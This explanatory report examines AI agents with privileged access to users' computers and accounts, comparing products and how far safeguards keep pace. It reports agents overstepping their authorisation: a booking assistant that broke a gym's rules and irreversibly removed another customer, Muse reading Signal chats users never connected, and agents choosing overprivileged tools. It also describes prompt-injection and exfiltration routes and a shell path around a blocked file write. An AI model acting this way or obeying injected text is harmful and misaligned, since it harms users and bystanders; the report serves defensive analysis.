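# Privileged System Access for AI Agents and Whether Safety Controls Keep Pace

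## What privileged access is and how an agent uses it

An AI agent is software that runs an AI model in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary code carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks again until it produces a final answer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any software the model can call, such as a web search, a calendar lookup or a command line.

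People now use agents to sort mail, write code, book gym classes and pay bills. Many of these jobs need privileged access, which operating systems keep from ordinary apps. It is permission to read or change all of a user's files and other apps, run system commands, and use accounts the user has logged in to. Anyone deciding whether to grant it needs to know how an agent turns an instruction into an action, because each safeguard applies at a specific step in that process.

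### From a sentence to a payment

A language model cannot operate a computer by itself. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from text to a probability for each possible next fragment of text, with no side effects and no notion of an action. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, passes its actions to the computer and applies limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle an agent repeats in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern. Suppose a user types "find the invoice in my mail and pay it".

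1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of every available tool, some facts about the machine, and the user's request.
2. The model produces text in reply. This is either a message for the user or a tool call, meaning a structured line that names a tool and its inputs: search the mail, for the word "invoice". Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet.
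3. The harness reads that line and compares it with its rules. It may refuse, go ahead, or show an approval prompt, which is a request that the user allow or refuse the action. Under automatic approval, software makes that decision, or no one does.
4. If the action goes ahead, the harness passes it on. For mail stored on the computer it asks the operating system to open the files, and the operating system checks which user account and which app the request comes from. For mail on a provider's server it sends a request over the internet with a credential the user granted earlier.
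5. The harness adds the result, say the text of three emails, to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model. The model's next outputs might be to open an attachment, load the bank's page, fill in a payee and an amount, and press "confirm".
6. When the model produces a message in place of a tool call ("I paid the invoice"), the loop stops and control returns to the user.

A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin, and the user may see few of them. Pirch and colleagues note that the harness's settings determine how much of the record the user sees. They studied agents similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines. In these agents, an incoming message or a timer can start the loop, so a person doesn't have to.

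In this sequence, the operating system checks only that the request comes from an account and an app with permission to open the mail. It cannot determine whether the user wanted this particular message opened or this particular payee paid. The emails also enter the same prompt as the user's request. Codex labels each item in a prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, but these labels only guide the model, and the computer does not enforce them.

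### The routes by which agents act

The oldest and most powerful route is the shell, the text interface through which a user types commands to the operating system. Codex's default tool accepts a shell command and runs it, so the agent can do most of what a person could do at the keyboard. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains that macOS traces a command's request for protected files back to the app that launched the command. Many users therefore give the Terminal app Full Disk Access, a permission that lets an app read nearly all of a user's data, including mail, messages and browsing history. An agent started from Terminal then gets the same access, even if the user granted the permission years earlier for another purpose.

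Agents can also operate apps through the screen. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns a place to click or text to type. This is slow, but it works on apps that weren't designed for agents. macOS requires separate user permission for the accessibility and automation features that let one app control another because, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, those features could otherwise circumvent the other protections. For example, an app that can press buttons in Mail could reach messages without opening Mail's files.

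A logged-in browser is even more convenient because the agent needs no password. Websites recognise a returning user by a small file in the browser, and they treat any request from that browser as the user's own. According to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, some developers offer a "logged out" mode in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. An agent in that mode can compare prices but can't pay an invoice through the user's account.

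Agents can also use connectors, which are links that the user switches on inside an agent product to give the agent access to a service or data source such as email. Many rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. When a connector reaches an online mailbox, the request goes to the mail provider's servers, so access depends on the scope the user accepted when linking the account, not on the file permissions on the user's computer.

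A limit on one of these routes can leave the others open. The usual strong limit is a sandbox, which restricts the files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. The computer enforces these restrictions whatever the model outputs, but they apply only to tools that run inside the sandbox. Bolin states that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. In experiments on three coding agents, Li and colleagues found a similar gap in a different place. When the file tool blocked a write, the same write succeeded through the shell.

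### Ambient authority and least privilege

The problem of programs having more access than they need predates AI agents. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) complained that virtually every program, even Solitaire, ran with its user's full authority. Solitaire needed only to draw a window and save a score, but it could also read the user's email and delete any file the user could delete. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a door that has no key and opens for any approved visitor. An agent's ambient authority consists of the powers it inherits from the user account it runs under, whether or not its task requires them.

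Operating systems have restricted app access more since then. Macs, for instance, now require consent before an app reads the Documents or Downloads folder. But according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), OpenClaw and two similar agents, Nanobot and PicoClaw, still run with the full privileges of whoever launches them, and every component inside them has the same privileges.

The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Few people in security dispute the rule, but it is hard to work out what a task requires before the program has run. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro illustrated this with two Unix commands that both copy one file into another. The command *cp* receives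 two file names and looks the files up itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. With *cat*, the shell opens the two files first and hands them over, so *cat* needs access only to those two.

The *cp* command is given the name of the file to copy, but an agent told to "find the invoice" has to search the mailbox to learn which message matters. The access it needs also changes during the task, from reading broadly, to opening one attachment, to sending one sum to one payee. A permission fixed at the outset has to cover all of these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly calls for a scope that adjusts as the task evolves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) breaks this into separate decisions, including which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the tool the model selected, and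 what the inputs are. For the invoice, the payee and the amount matter most, and a yes-or-no permission to "use the bank" limits neither.

Narrow permissions cause false refusals and delays, and someone has to answer the extra questions. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro warned in 2005 that granting authority piece by piece meant "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes". Leaving the choice to the model does not look promising either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

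### Why an agent differs from a backup program

Full Disk Access existed long before agents did. Apple told developers on October 2, 2026, that the permission bypasses the usual controls so that backup apps can work (quoted in Gruber, 2026, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*). By November, the Mac's settings screen described it as meant only for apps that copy or scan everything (Tsai, 2026, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*). Millions of people trust a backup program with all their files, so it is reasonable to ask why an agent with the same permission should worry them more.

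One reason is that a backup program's developer decides what it does before shipping it, while an agent's actions are determined at run time. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that access rules normally attach to a program with a stated function, but with a language model "there is no program", because the same model can behave like any number of them. Pirch and colleagues observed that skills, the written instructions users add to extend an agent, are similarly unpredictable. One skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and whatever else is in the prompt. A reviewer can learn what a backup program will do by reading its code, but reading an agent's harness shows only the much wider range of things the agent could do.

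The other reason is that the agent acts on what it reads, and strangers wrote much of it. A backup program copies an email containing the words "send the money to this account instead" like any other, but an agent may obey it. Prompt injection is text placed in something the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate.

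David C compares language models with databases. Attackers once slipped commands into web forms, and databases would run them. Engineers fixed this by making the database handle commands and data separately, so that data could never run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because everything in its prompt is text from which it predicts the next fragment. Developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions, or label text that comes from outside. Both reduce the risk, but David C doubts that anything will remove it. He advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can call, and to put the limits outside the model.

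A backup program with an exploitable bug also gives an attacker everything it can read, which was the point about Solitaire, so the contrast between backup software and an agent can be overstated. But that attacker has to find a bug, which the developer can then fix. To exploit an agent, an attacker may only need to place a paragraph where the agent will read it, and if David C is right, developers will have no equivalent fix.

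### How it goes wrong

The danger peculiar to agents is that an attacker can take control of them through what they read. In the invoice case, the attacker sends an email with hidden text that changes the payee. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email that leads a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced this guidance jointly with the Directorate and four other agencies. Testers usually express the risk as an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted.

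Flaws in the agent's software are a more familiar problem, but the stakes are higher because of the access the software has. In September 2026 the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse, Meta's AI assistant, that could let an attacker redirect voice data and insert prompts, as Tech Times UK's *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (2026) reported. The flaw is less alarming than the headline because the attacker would already need access to the Mac. However, the attacker could use Muse's permissions to reach data they could not otherwise read.

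An agent can overstep without any attacker involved, by going beyond what the user authorised while trying to do the job. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved either action.

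An agent that avoids one of these failures may still be prone to the others. An agent with flawless code can still obey a stranger's email, and a model that ignores every hidden instruction might still remove someone from a waiting list. A sandbox can reduce the damage on the user's machine in all three cases, but it does not protect against a payment that the bank accepts as the user's own.

Li and colleagues argue that agents took on the functions of an operating system within about three years, while the matching protections arrived late, in part, and mostly as advice to the model. Of 116 mechanisms in operating-system textbooks, they found 65 with no counterpart in agents. A missing mechanism does not show that a break-in has occurred, and their experiments tested whether boundaries held, not how often attacks succeed. They also found sandboxes in essentially every agent they examined,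 so some protection has accompanied the access. How much protection there is, and how well it works, has to be judged case by case, by checking whether working limits and tests are added when an agent's access grows, later, or not at all.

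## How developers compete to give agents deeper access

In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of its Claude model that could operate a computer by reading screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. It was meant for programmers, and Anthropic advised them to run it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. By September 2026 Meta was offering people in the US free use of an agent that could, with permission, read the files and messages on their own Macs.

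### The first agents worked at a distance

Most early agents had little contact with the user's own machine. Google's Project Mariner, announced in December 2024, could act only in the open Chrome tab and was available only to a small group of testers. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a browser on OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT agent followed that July with a whole virtual computer, on which, VentureBeat reported, it could download files, run commands and log in to the user's accounts. Running agents remotely protected the files on the user's laptop but gave much less protection to the user's mailbox, which an agent in a data centre can still empty.

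Meanwhile, ChatGPT's Mac app had started to read content in other apps. MacRumors' *ChatGPT for Mac Can Now Read Your Apple Notes* (2024) describes a feature for paying subscribers, who had to switch on "Work with Apps" and choose which apps to include. The feature saved them from copying and pasting, but ChatGPT did not operate the apps.

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, an academic survey of 30 agents as of December 31, 2025, found that developers released or substantially upgraded 24 of them in 2024 and 2025. This is weak evidence of a surge, because the survey covered prominent products available at the time, which tend to be recent. A more informative finding is that browser agents ran at the top two of five levels of autonomy, where the user mostly approves or watches.

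### OpenAI moves onto the Mac

In October 2025 OpenAI bought Software Applications Incorporated, whose assistant Sky could see a Mac's screen and act in its apps. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Acquires AI Startup Founded by Former Apple Employees* (2025) reports that some of the founders had helped create the technology behind Apple's Shortcuts app. OpenAI (2025) said it would bring Sky's "deep macOS integration" into ChatGPT and hire the whole team, which Bloomberg put at roughly a dozen people.

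In April 2026, Codex, previously used mainly for writing code, began to operate Mac apps with its own cursor, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026). MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* traces the method to Sky. Codex uses an advanced macOS accessibility feature, while most rivals, including the Claude app and Perplexity's Personal Computer, combine screen recording with simulated clicks and Apple's scripting language.

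This access came with limits. OpenAI's *Computer Use* documentation, in a copy from June 2026, tells users to install a plugin, grant two macOS permissions and then approve each app. Codex cannot operate terminal apps or itself, since that could bypass its security policies. It also cannot log in as an administrator or approve macOS permission prompts. But approval covers a whole app, and if the app is a browser, Codex can act on every site where the user is signed in. The user can also choose "Always allow", which lets Codex open that app without further approval.

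In May OpenAI let Codex work while the Mac was locked. Users could send it a task from their phone, and it would use the apps they had allowed, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). But OpenAI tells users in its safety guidance to "stay present" when a task involves payments, credentials or security settings. To follow that guidance, a user who locks the Mac and leaves has to predict which tasks will involve them.

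On July 9 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks that uses Codex technology. It can act across the user's apps and files and work on a project for hours, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Stuff reported that the desktop version was available on Windows and Mac to users on every plan, including the free one. Control of desktop apps had gone from a coding tool to a free general product in twelve weeks. Events such as new Gmail messages and Slack posts can also trigger a task in Work without the user starting it, according to an OpenAI help page.

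On August 20 OpenAI added a plugin that searches, drafts and sends texts through Apple's Messages app. It is off until the user installs it, and MacRumors (2026) reported that it needs Full Disk Access as well as access to contact names and automation tools. ChatGPT must get approval for each message it sends unless the user grants persistent approval, which OpenAI warns against. Ari Weinstein, an OpenAI employee and co-founder of Sky, announced the plugin, according to Deep News' *Is the Mac's Security Promise Broken?* The agent could already use Messages through the screen, and the plugin made that access faster and broader. One sample prompt in OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* has the agent look through Messages for trip ideas from a friend.

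OpenAI told Sataua, for *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (2026), that the plugin reads messages only when a request calls for them and does not upload the user's history. Desktop conversations, including any texts ChatGPT has pulled into them, stay on the Mac by default. However, OpenAI says on a help page that, for Work chats in general, messages and task context may be stored in the cloud even when the work runs locally.

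### Meta catches up in six weeks

Meta started later but moved faster. On August 5, 2026, it released Muse Code, a coding agent that runs in the terminal (Hall, 2026, *Meta launches Muse Code AI coding agent for macOS and Linux*). Two weeks later, it released a Mac app for its Meta AI assistant that could read the text in another window if the user granted Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions. 9to5Mac described this as "context gathering rather than computer control for now".

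That "for now" ended after 29 days, with a different Meta product. Muse, a personal agent for the general public, launched on September 8, and its Mac app followed on September 17. The first version ran in Meta's cloud, where each user's agent had its own virtual machine with a browser. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that a second program, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and that Muse checks with the user before sending an email or buying something. Users choose which services to connect, and they can let Muse read their email without letting it send any.

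The Mac app extended this to the user's own computer. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, reported that with permission it reaches local files, Messages, Notes and Calendar, and that it keeps running after the user closes the window. Tsai (2026), in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse*, collected press accounts that also list mail, along with one user's complaint that Muse knew about messages he had not given it access to. At launch Meta also promised a "Confidential VM" for later in the year, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta could not read the data. The Mac access arrived nine days after launch, when the encryption was not yet available.

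### The platform owners, Anthropic and OpenClaw

Anthropic extended Claude's access in smaller steps. In August 2025 it gave a Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers, and in January 2026 it released Cowork, which works on files in a folder the user picks. Microsoft began testing agents inside Windows in late 2025. It left the feature off by default and gave each agent a separate account on the machine, which directly addresses the problem of ambient authority.

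Google and Apple started from a different position because they already had users' data. In January 2026 Google introduced an optional setting that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, photos and search history. In June 2024 Apple had shown a version of Siri that could find things across messages and apps, but it postponed the release in March 2025. A revamped Siri built on Google's models came out in mid-2026, but in August Deep News reported that the version able to search messages was not due until the autumn.

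OpenClaw runs with its user's full privileges and has the fewest built-in restrictions of the agents covered here. OpenAI hired its creator, Peter Steinberger, in February 2026. OpenClaw was popular with programmers, but agents like it had "yet to catch on widely" when Muse launched, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026).

Chinese companies developed five of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index. The boldest Chinese experiment was probably ByteDance's phone assistant, which launched in December 2025 built into a ZTE handset and could tap through other companies' apps. Within days, ByteDance stopped it from operating WeChat and restricted it in banking and payment apps.

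The table sets out the access and starting conditions of the main desktop and personal agents at their release.

| Product | What it can reach | Starting condition | What the user must grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Files in chosen folders, plus connectors | No folder selected | Each folder and connector |
| Codex computer use, April 2026 | Windows, menus and clipboard of allowed apps, including a logged-in browser | Off | Plugin, Screen Recording, Accessibility, then each app |
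| ChatGPT's Messages plugin, August 2026 | iMessage, SMS and RCS conversations | Off; when on, each outgoing message needs approval | Plugin, Full Disk Access, contact names, automation and Accessibility |
| Muse in the cloud, September 2026 | Its own browser and connected services | Approval needed for emails and purchases | Each service, with a choice of read or send for email |
| Muse for Mac, September 2026 | Local files, Messages, Notes, Calendar, Mail | Access only with permission | Permission on the Mac |
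| OpenClaw | Whatever the launching account can reach | Full privileges of that account | Any extra permissions the operating system requires |

Nearly all of these start with access turned off, so the defaults are better than the headlines suggest. But users can now grant more access in one sitting, and the agent can then work on its own for longer.

### Why developers want the access

Developers want deeper access mainly because an assistant with more of the user's context can do more for that user, and they say so openly. When OpenAI bought Sky, it wrote that progress in AI also depends on interfaces that "understand context". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, spoke of "bringing AI directly into the tools people use every day". In Meta's launch example, Muse helps with a dinner party by turning a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list, and remembers the guests' dietary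 restrictions before it sends the invitations. These tasks require access to the saved video, a memory of the friends and an account that can send the invitations, but not a brilliant model.

According to Fortune (2026), Meta wants people to let an always-on agent track their sleep, watch video of their workouts and be present in the kitchen with their child. Other developers also want deeper access. Lookout told Sataua that the permissions and capabilities of AI apps on phones had kept growing over the previous year. Lookout sells mobile security, so it has an interest in the finding, but the trend fits the product history.

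Access may also keep customers from leaving. Someone who has installed the Messages plugin, granted its permissions, connected a calendar and built up a list of always-allowed apps would have to repeat much of that with a rival. The agent's memory is even harder to move. Meta advertises that Muse gets "sharper along the way", which implies that a new agent would be less sharp at first. Developers don't say they seek access to lock people in, so this motive is an inference. But they do act as if the effort of switching matters. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic introduced a tool for importing memories from other chatbots.

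Setup effort also discourages adoption, so a developer trying to win new users has reason to reduce it. Meta promises "no learning curve", a selling point for a mass-market agent. But some of the steps that slow new users down are the ones where they decide what the agent may access.

The third motive concerns the companies that own the platforms. Google already holds its users' mail and photos. When it launched its personal setting for Gemini, it presented this as an advantage because users didn't have to send their data anywhere new. Apple controls Messages. A rival has to ask users for access that the platform owner already has, and it can ask only through the permissions the owner has built.

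Some requests are so broad partly because Apple offers developers no narrower permission. OpenAI told Sataua that its plugin relies on existing macOS capabilities, not on a new Messages interface that Apple built for ChatGPT. So a user who wants help with a few conversations has to grant Full Disk Access, which also opens mail and browsing history. OpenAI chose to ship the plugin on those terms. Apple has reasons to withhold a narrower permission, including privacy, though critics suspect it of favouring its own assistant. Developers can also avoid the Mac App Store's stricter rules by distributing their apps elsewhere. The ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI apps for Mac are all absent from the store, and the Apple commentator John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, explains that ChatGPT and Claude do too many things outside the sandbox it requires.

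### Whether competition weakens caution

The worry that competition will weaken safety limits rests on three premises: users prefer agents with more access, safety limits make agents less useful, and a developer that keeps strict limits therefore loses users to one that doesn't and eventually loosens them. If all three hold, good intentions at any one company will not help much.

Developers are certainly racing one another. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) described Meta as trying to keep pace with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which had made major model announcements that week. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, wrote in June 2026 that agents were advancing rapidly "as security solutions strive to keep pace". Developers could race on capability without weakening safety, though, so the claims that they are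 racing and that safety is suffering need separate evidence.

There is moderate support for the claim that deeper access attracts users. Muse passed 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, according to a Sensor Tower count that Columbus cites, but it was free, it had Meta's reach behind it, and its Mac app wasn't out for most of that period. OpenClaw is a counterexample, since it offered more access than almost any other product but remained a product for enthusiasts. Users seem to prefer access that takes little effort to grant. This is not reassuring, because part of that effort is reading what they are about to allow.

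**Limits make agents less useful.** The evidence for this is stronger, and some of it comes from Meta. Its "Agents Rule of Two", reproduced in docs.rs' *rho-cli 0.1.28*, is based on the need to balance an agent's "utility and flexibility" against the harm that prompt injection can do. The rule names three properties: the agent processes content that an attacker could have written, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session unless a person supervises it. An agent that reads an emailed invoice and pays it has all three. Removing any one of them would prevent the agent from doing the job, and supervising it takes the user's time.

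Some limits barely inconvenience the user, however. Muse can log in to a site without exposing the password to the model, because the password is stored separately. Its payment service generates a one-time card, so the real number stays hidden. OpenAI bars Codex from operating terminal apps, but this matters little because Codex has its own shell tool. Limits make agents less useful mainly when they interrupt people or rule out a task, rather than working in the background.

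If competition is making developers less cautious, they would probably remove the prompts that interrupt users before other safeguards. OpenAI's changes roughly fit this pattern. It has added an "Always allow" option for apps and persistent approval for texts, and it lets its agent work on a locked Mac. But a company that found its prompts annoying and mostly pointless would probably make the same changes, so they don't prove that OpenAI was responding to pressure from rivals.

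The weakest step in the argument is the claim that cautious developers lose users. Several developers have delayed, narrowed or withdrawn a feature, and the evidence from their cases is mixed.

- Microsoft announced Recall, which takes regular screenshots of a PC and makes them searchable, in May 2024. Security researchers showed how easily an intruder could copy the data. Microsoft made the feature opt-in, strengthened its protections and held back general release until April 2025. Recall is not an agent, but it involves the same kind of access, and public criticism changed it.
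- Anthropic limited its Chrome extension to 1,000 testers because of prompt injection, and blocked it from financial sites. It opened the extension to all paying subscribers about four months later. OpenAI had released its own browser, Atlas, in between. Anthropic said its defences had improved, and both explanations could be true.
- OpenAI withheld computer use from the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland at launch, and heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* reported the same exclusion for locked use. OpenAI gives no reason in its documentation. Regulation is the obvious guess, and if that is right, the credit goes to lawmakers more than to the company.
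- OpenAI withdrew Atlas in July 2026 after ten months, according to Hale (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. This was hardly a retreat from browser access. ChatGPT's desktop app has a built-in browser and can also work in Chrome, as a guide from OpenAI explains.
- Apple's delay to Siri was the longest, but its executives blamed reliability. Apple paid $250 million to settle a lawsuit from disappointed buyers, Deep News reported. It also reported record iPhone revenue for the last quarter of 2025, with the promised Siri still missing.

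None of these companies visibly lost many users by waiting. Apple is a poor test because few people change phones over an assistant, and a start-up with nothing else to sell might have done worse. Still, the argument can hold even if its third premise is weak, because developers only have to believe that waiting would hurt them. Meta seems to have believed something like this, since it went from a coding agent to an agent inside people's Messages in six weeks.

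### The reply that trust sells

Developers can answer that people won't give a product they distrust access to their email, so competition should reward security as well. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) described the launch as a bet that people will more readily adopt agents that are simpler and trustworthy. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta hired three founders of the AI security company Virtue AI, including the researchers Bo Li and Dawn Song, to strengthen its work on agents. Meta also did substantial engineering to build Sentinel and the separate credential store before Muse had any public users.

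Trust seems to matter more to business customers, who employ people to read the terms. According to an OpenAI help page on approvals for connected apps, "Always allow" is available for some personal accounts but not for members of managed workspaces, where an employer controls the settings.

Ordinary users are in a weaker position because they can see within minutes whether an agent books the table, but most will never find out how well it resists a malicious email. A developer can therefore win their trust by describing its security well, whether or not that security is good. The harms are also severe but rare, so they are easy to discount. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in a statement quoted by Fast Company Middle East that agents could leak medical information or "even deplete bank accounts" with minimal input from the user.

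The reply also leaves out people who never chose the product. When someone connects ChatGPT to Messages, their friends' texts become searchable too. The security expert Paul Walsh pointed out to Sataua that those friends "will never be notified". Because they aren't customers, the developer doesn't lose a sale if they object.

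## Listing what an agent can reach

Before judging an agent's safeguards, a reviewer needs a list of what the agent could reach if something went wrong. The developer can't supply the whole list because much of an agent's reach depends on how the user has set up the computer. The same product might reach one folder on one Mac and a client's web server on another. The list should cover everything the agent could do, which is usually far more than the user wants it to do.

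### The inventory, in order

A list of what an agent can reach starts with the account it runs under. On a Mac, Activity Monitor shows the account beside each running program. If it is the user's everyday account, the agent inherits that account's powers. A separate account limits the agent because macOS checks the account and the app independently before it opens a protected file. According to The Eclectic Light Company, Full Disk Access cannot override the file permissions that belong to accounts. AiMessage's *Permissions*, the documentation for a small program that reads and sends texts, explains that the program cannot open the Messages database without Full Disk Access, whatever the file permissions allow.

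Running an agent on a separate computer is a stronger limit on what it can reach. In *I'll Wait*, Gruber (2026) wrote that he might try Muse on a Mac, but not on his own Mac. But a second machine costs money and is cut off from the work the user wants help with, according to *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026).

The next items to list are the files and stored secrets the agent can open. On a Mac, this means checking whether the agent, or the app that launches it, has Full Disk Access, which covers writing as well as reading. *CCATP #844* (podfeet, 2026) describes a utility by Adam Engst of the Mac newsletter TidBITS that only needs to read settings, but Apple makes him ask for read and write access to everything. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, Tsai (2026) has a similar complaint about his own spam filter, which needs only the user's mail.

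Passwords and keys need their own entries because each one gives access to something elsewhere. Huang and colleagues say that desktops commonly hold browser cookies, SSH keys (files used to log in to another computer) and API tokens (passwords that programs use for online services). If a laptop stores the key to a client's server, the server goes on the list too.

The third step covers the apps the agent can see or control, which macOS lists in its privacy settings under Accessibility, Automation and Screen Recording. Reading and acting can require different permissions. AiMessage, for example, needs Full Disk Access to read texts and Automation to send them.

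Screen permissions give an agent more access than many users expect. *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation'* (Ma, 2026) describes a Meta employee's report in November 2026 that Muse, Meta's AI assistant, had reminded her on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on the encrypted service Signal. *Meta's New AI Assistant Unexpectedly Accessed Private Signal Chats* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Reuters investigation, says that Muse read Signal chats through accessibility tools and screenshots on Macs and through notifications on Android phones. iPhones blocked this access. Muse did not break Signal's encryption on any device. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta called such cases isolated incidents. Even so, they show that an agent with these permissions may read anything that appears on the screen, including apps the user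 never connected. Because access differed by device, each device needs its own list of what the agent can reach.

The fourth step is to open the browser profile the agent uses and note which sites it can access without entering a password. Mail, banks, shops and the employer's systems matter most. If the browser fills in saved passwords automatically, the list should also include sites where the user is logged out but has a saved password.

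The next step is to list the connectors and record whether each one can only read or can also make changes. This is worth checking both in the agent's own settings and on the page where the mail provider or other service shows which apps have access. The provider enforces the scope, so its page is the better record. A connector that looks switched off in the agent's app may still have a working credential until the user revokes it with the provider.

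The sixth question is where the data goes. Most consumer agents use a model on the developer's servers, so whatever the agent reads leaves the computer as part of the prompt, even if the files stay on it. What the developer may do with that data depends on the terms and settings. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta can use the queries users send to one of its models unless they turn this off.

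The last step is to mark the actions that no one can undo. SiliconANGLE listed sending emails, booking flights and selling a car among the jobs people can give Muse. Backups can restore deleted files but can't recall a sent email. Huang and colleagues built TClone, a system that lets an agent work in a copy of the user's whole desktop and discards the copy if the work goes badly. Discarding the copy reverses damage to files, apps and browser settings, but not actions that affect the outside world, which TClone can also restrict.

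Suppose a freelance designer wants an agent to sort her mail and book her work trips. She installs it on her everyday Mac and grants every permission it requests. Her list might look like this:

| Question | What she finds |
|---|---|
| Account | Her own, with administrator rights |
| Files and secrets | Everything Full Disk Access opens, including mail, texts and client files, plus a key to one client's web server |
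| Apps | Messages and Calendar, and whatever is on the screen |
| Logged-in sites | Her bank, two airlines, a hotel site and her accounting service |
| Connectors | Email, with permission to read and send |
| Where data goes | The developer's servers, and any site the agent visits |
| Cannot be undone | Sent emails and texts, payments, non-refundable tickets, changes to files since the last backup |

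### Why combinations matter

Most of these entries look like ordinary conveniences on their own, but combining them creates risks. If the designer's bank confirms logins by text message, an agent with access to her browser and texts can pass a check meant to require her phone. Many sites reset a forgotten password by emailing a link, so an agent that can read her mail may be able to get into accounts that don't appear in the table.

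In 2025 Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker uses the untrusted content to give the agent instructions to read the private data and send it out, so removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

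The designer's agent has all three, each in more than one form. Her mail, texts and client files are private. Any stranger can send her an email, and hotel pages contain text she didn't write. The agent can send data out by email, by text message and even by ordinary browsing. If a hidden instruction gets it to open a web address with her passport number at the end, the site's owner has the number as soon as the page loads. Revoking the agent's permission to send email would still let it leak data through browsing.

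Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which lets an unsupervised agent have at most two of the rule's three properties, is broader than the trifecta because it also covers sensitive systems and the ability to change things. If the designer somehow blocked every way for the agent to send data out, an email could no longer make it leak her client files, but could still make it delete them. The agent would no longer have the full trifecta, but it would still need supervision under Meta's rule because it would have all three of that rule's properties.

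To comply with the rule, she has to give up one property. Booking travel requires the agent to read pages that strangers wrote and to change things, so she has to keep those two. But she can limit its access to private data and sensitive systems. If the agent ran in a separate Mac account without Full Disk Access, with a fresh browser profile and a mailbox used only for bookings, it would have no direct route to her texts, client files or bank.

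The agent would still have to pay. A single-use card number, like those Muse uses, protects her real card number but doesn't verify that the hotel is genuine. A way to spend her money is surely a sensitive system, so she should approve each payment herself. That might mean three or four approvals per trip, which seems bearable.

Her mail sorting could run as a separate agent that reads messages and moves them between folders, with no browser and no ability to send. Moving a message still counts as a change, so this agent also has all three properties, but the change is easy to reverse, and a reasonable person might let it run unsupervised. The rule is useful for finding dangerous combinations, but it doesn't account for how bad the worst outcome would be. It can also be too lenient, because an agent with nothing private to steal can still do damage if it follows a stranger's instructions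 and can change things.

Memory is another complication, because the rule applies to one session at a time. If an agent saves a note from a malicious hotel page on Monday and reads it back on Thursday while working on client files, it brings untrusted content into a session that seemed to have none. So the agent's memory belongs on the list, both as private data and as a possible source of hostile instructions.

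### How much of the access goes unused

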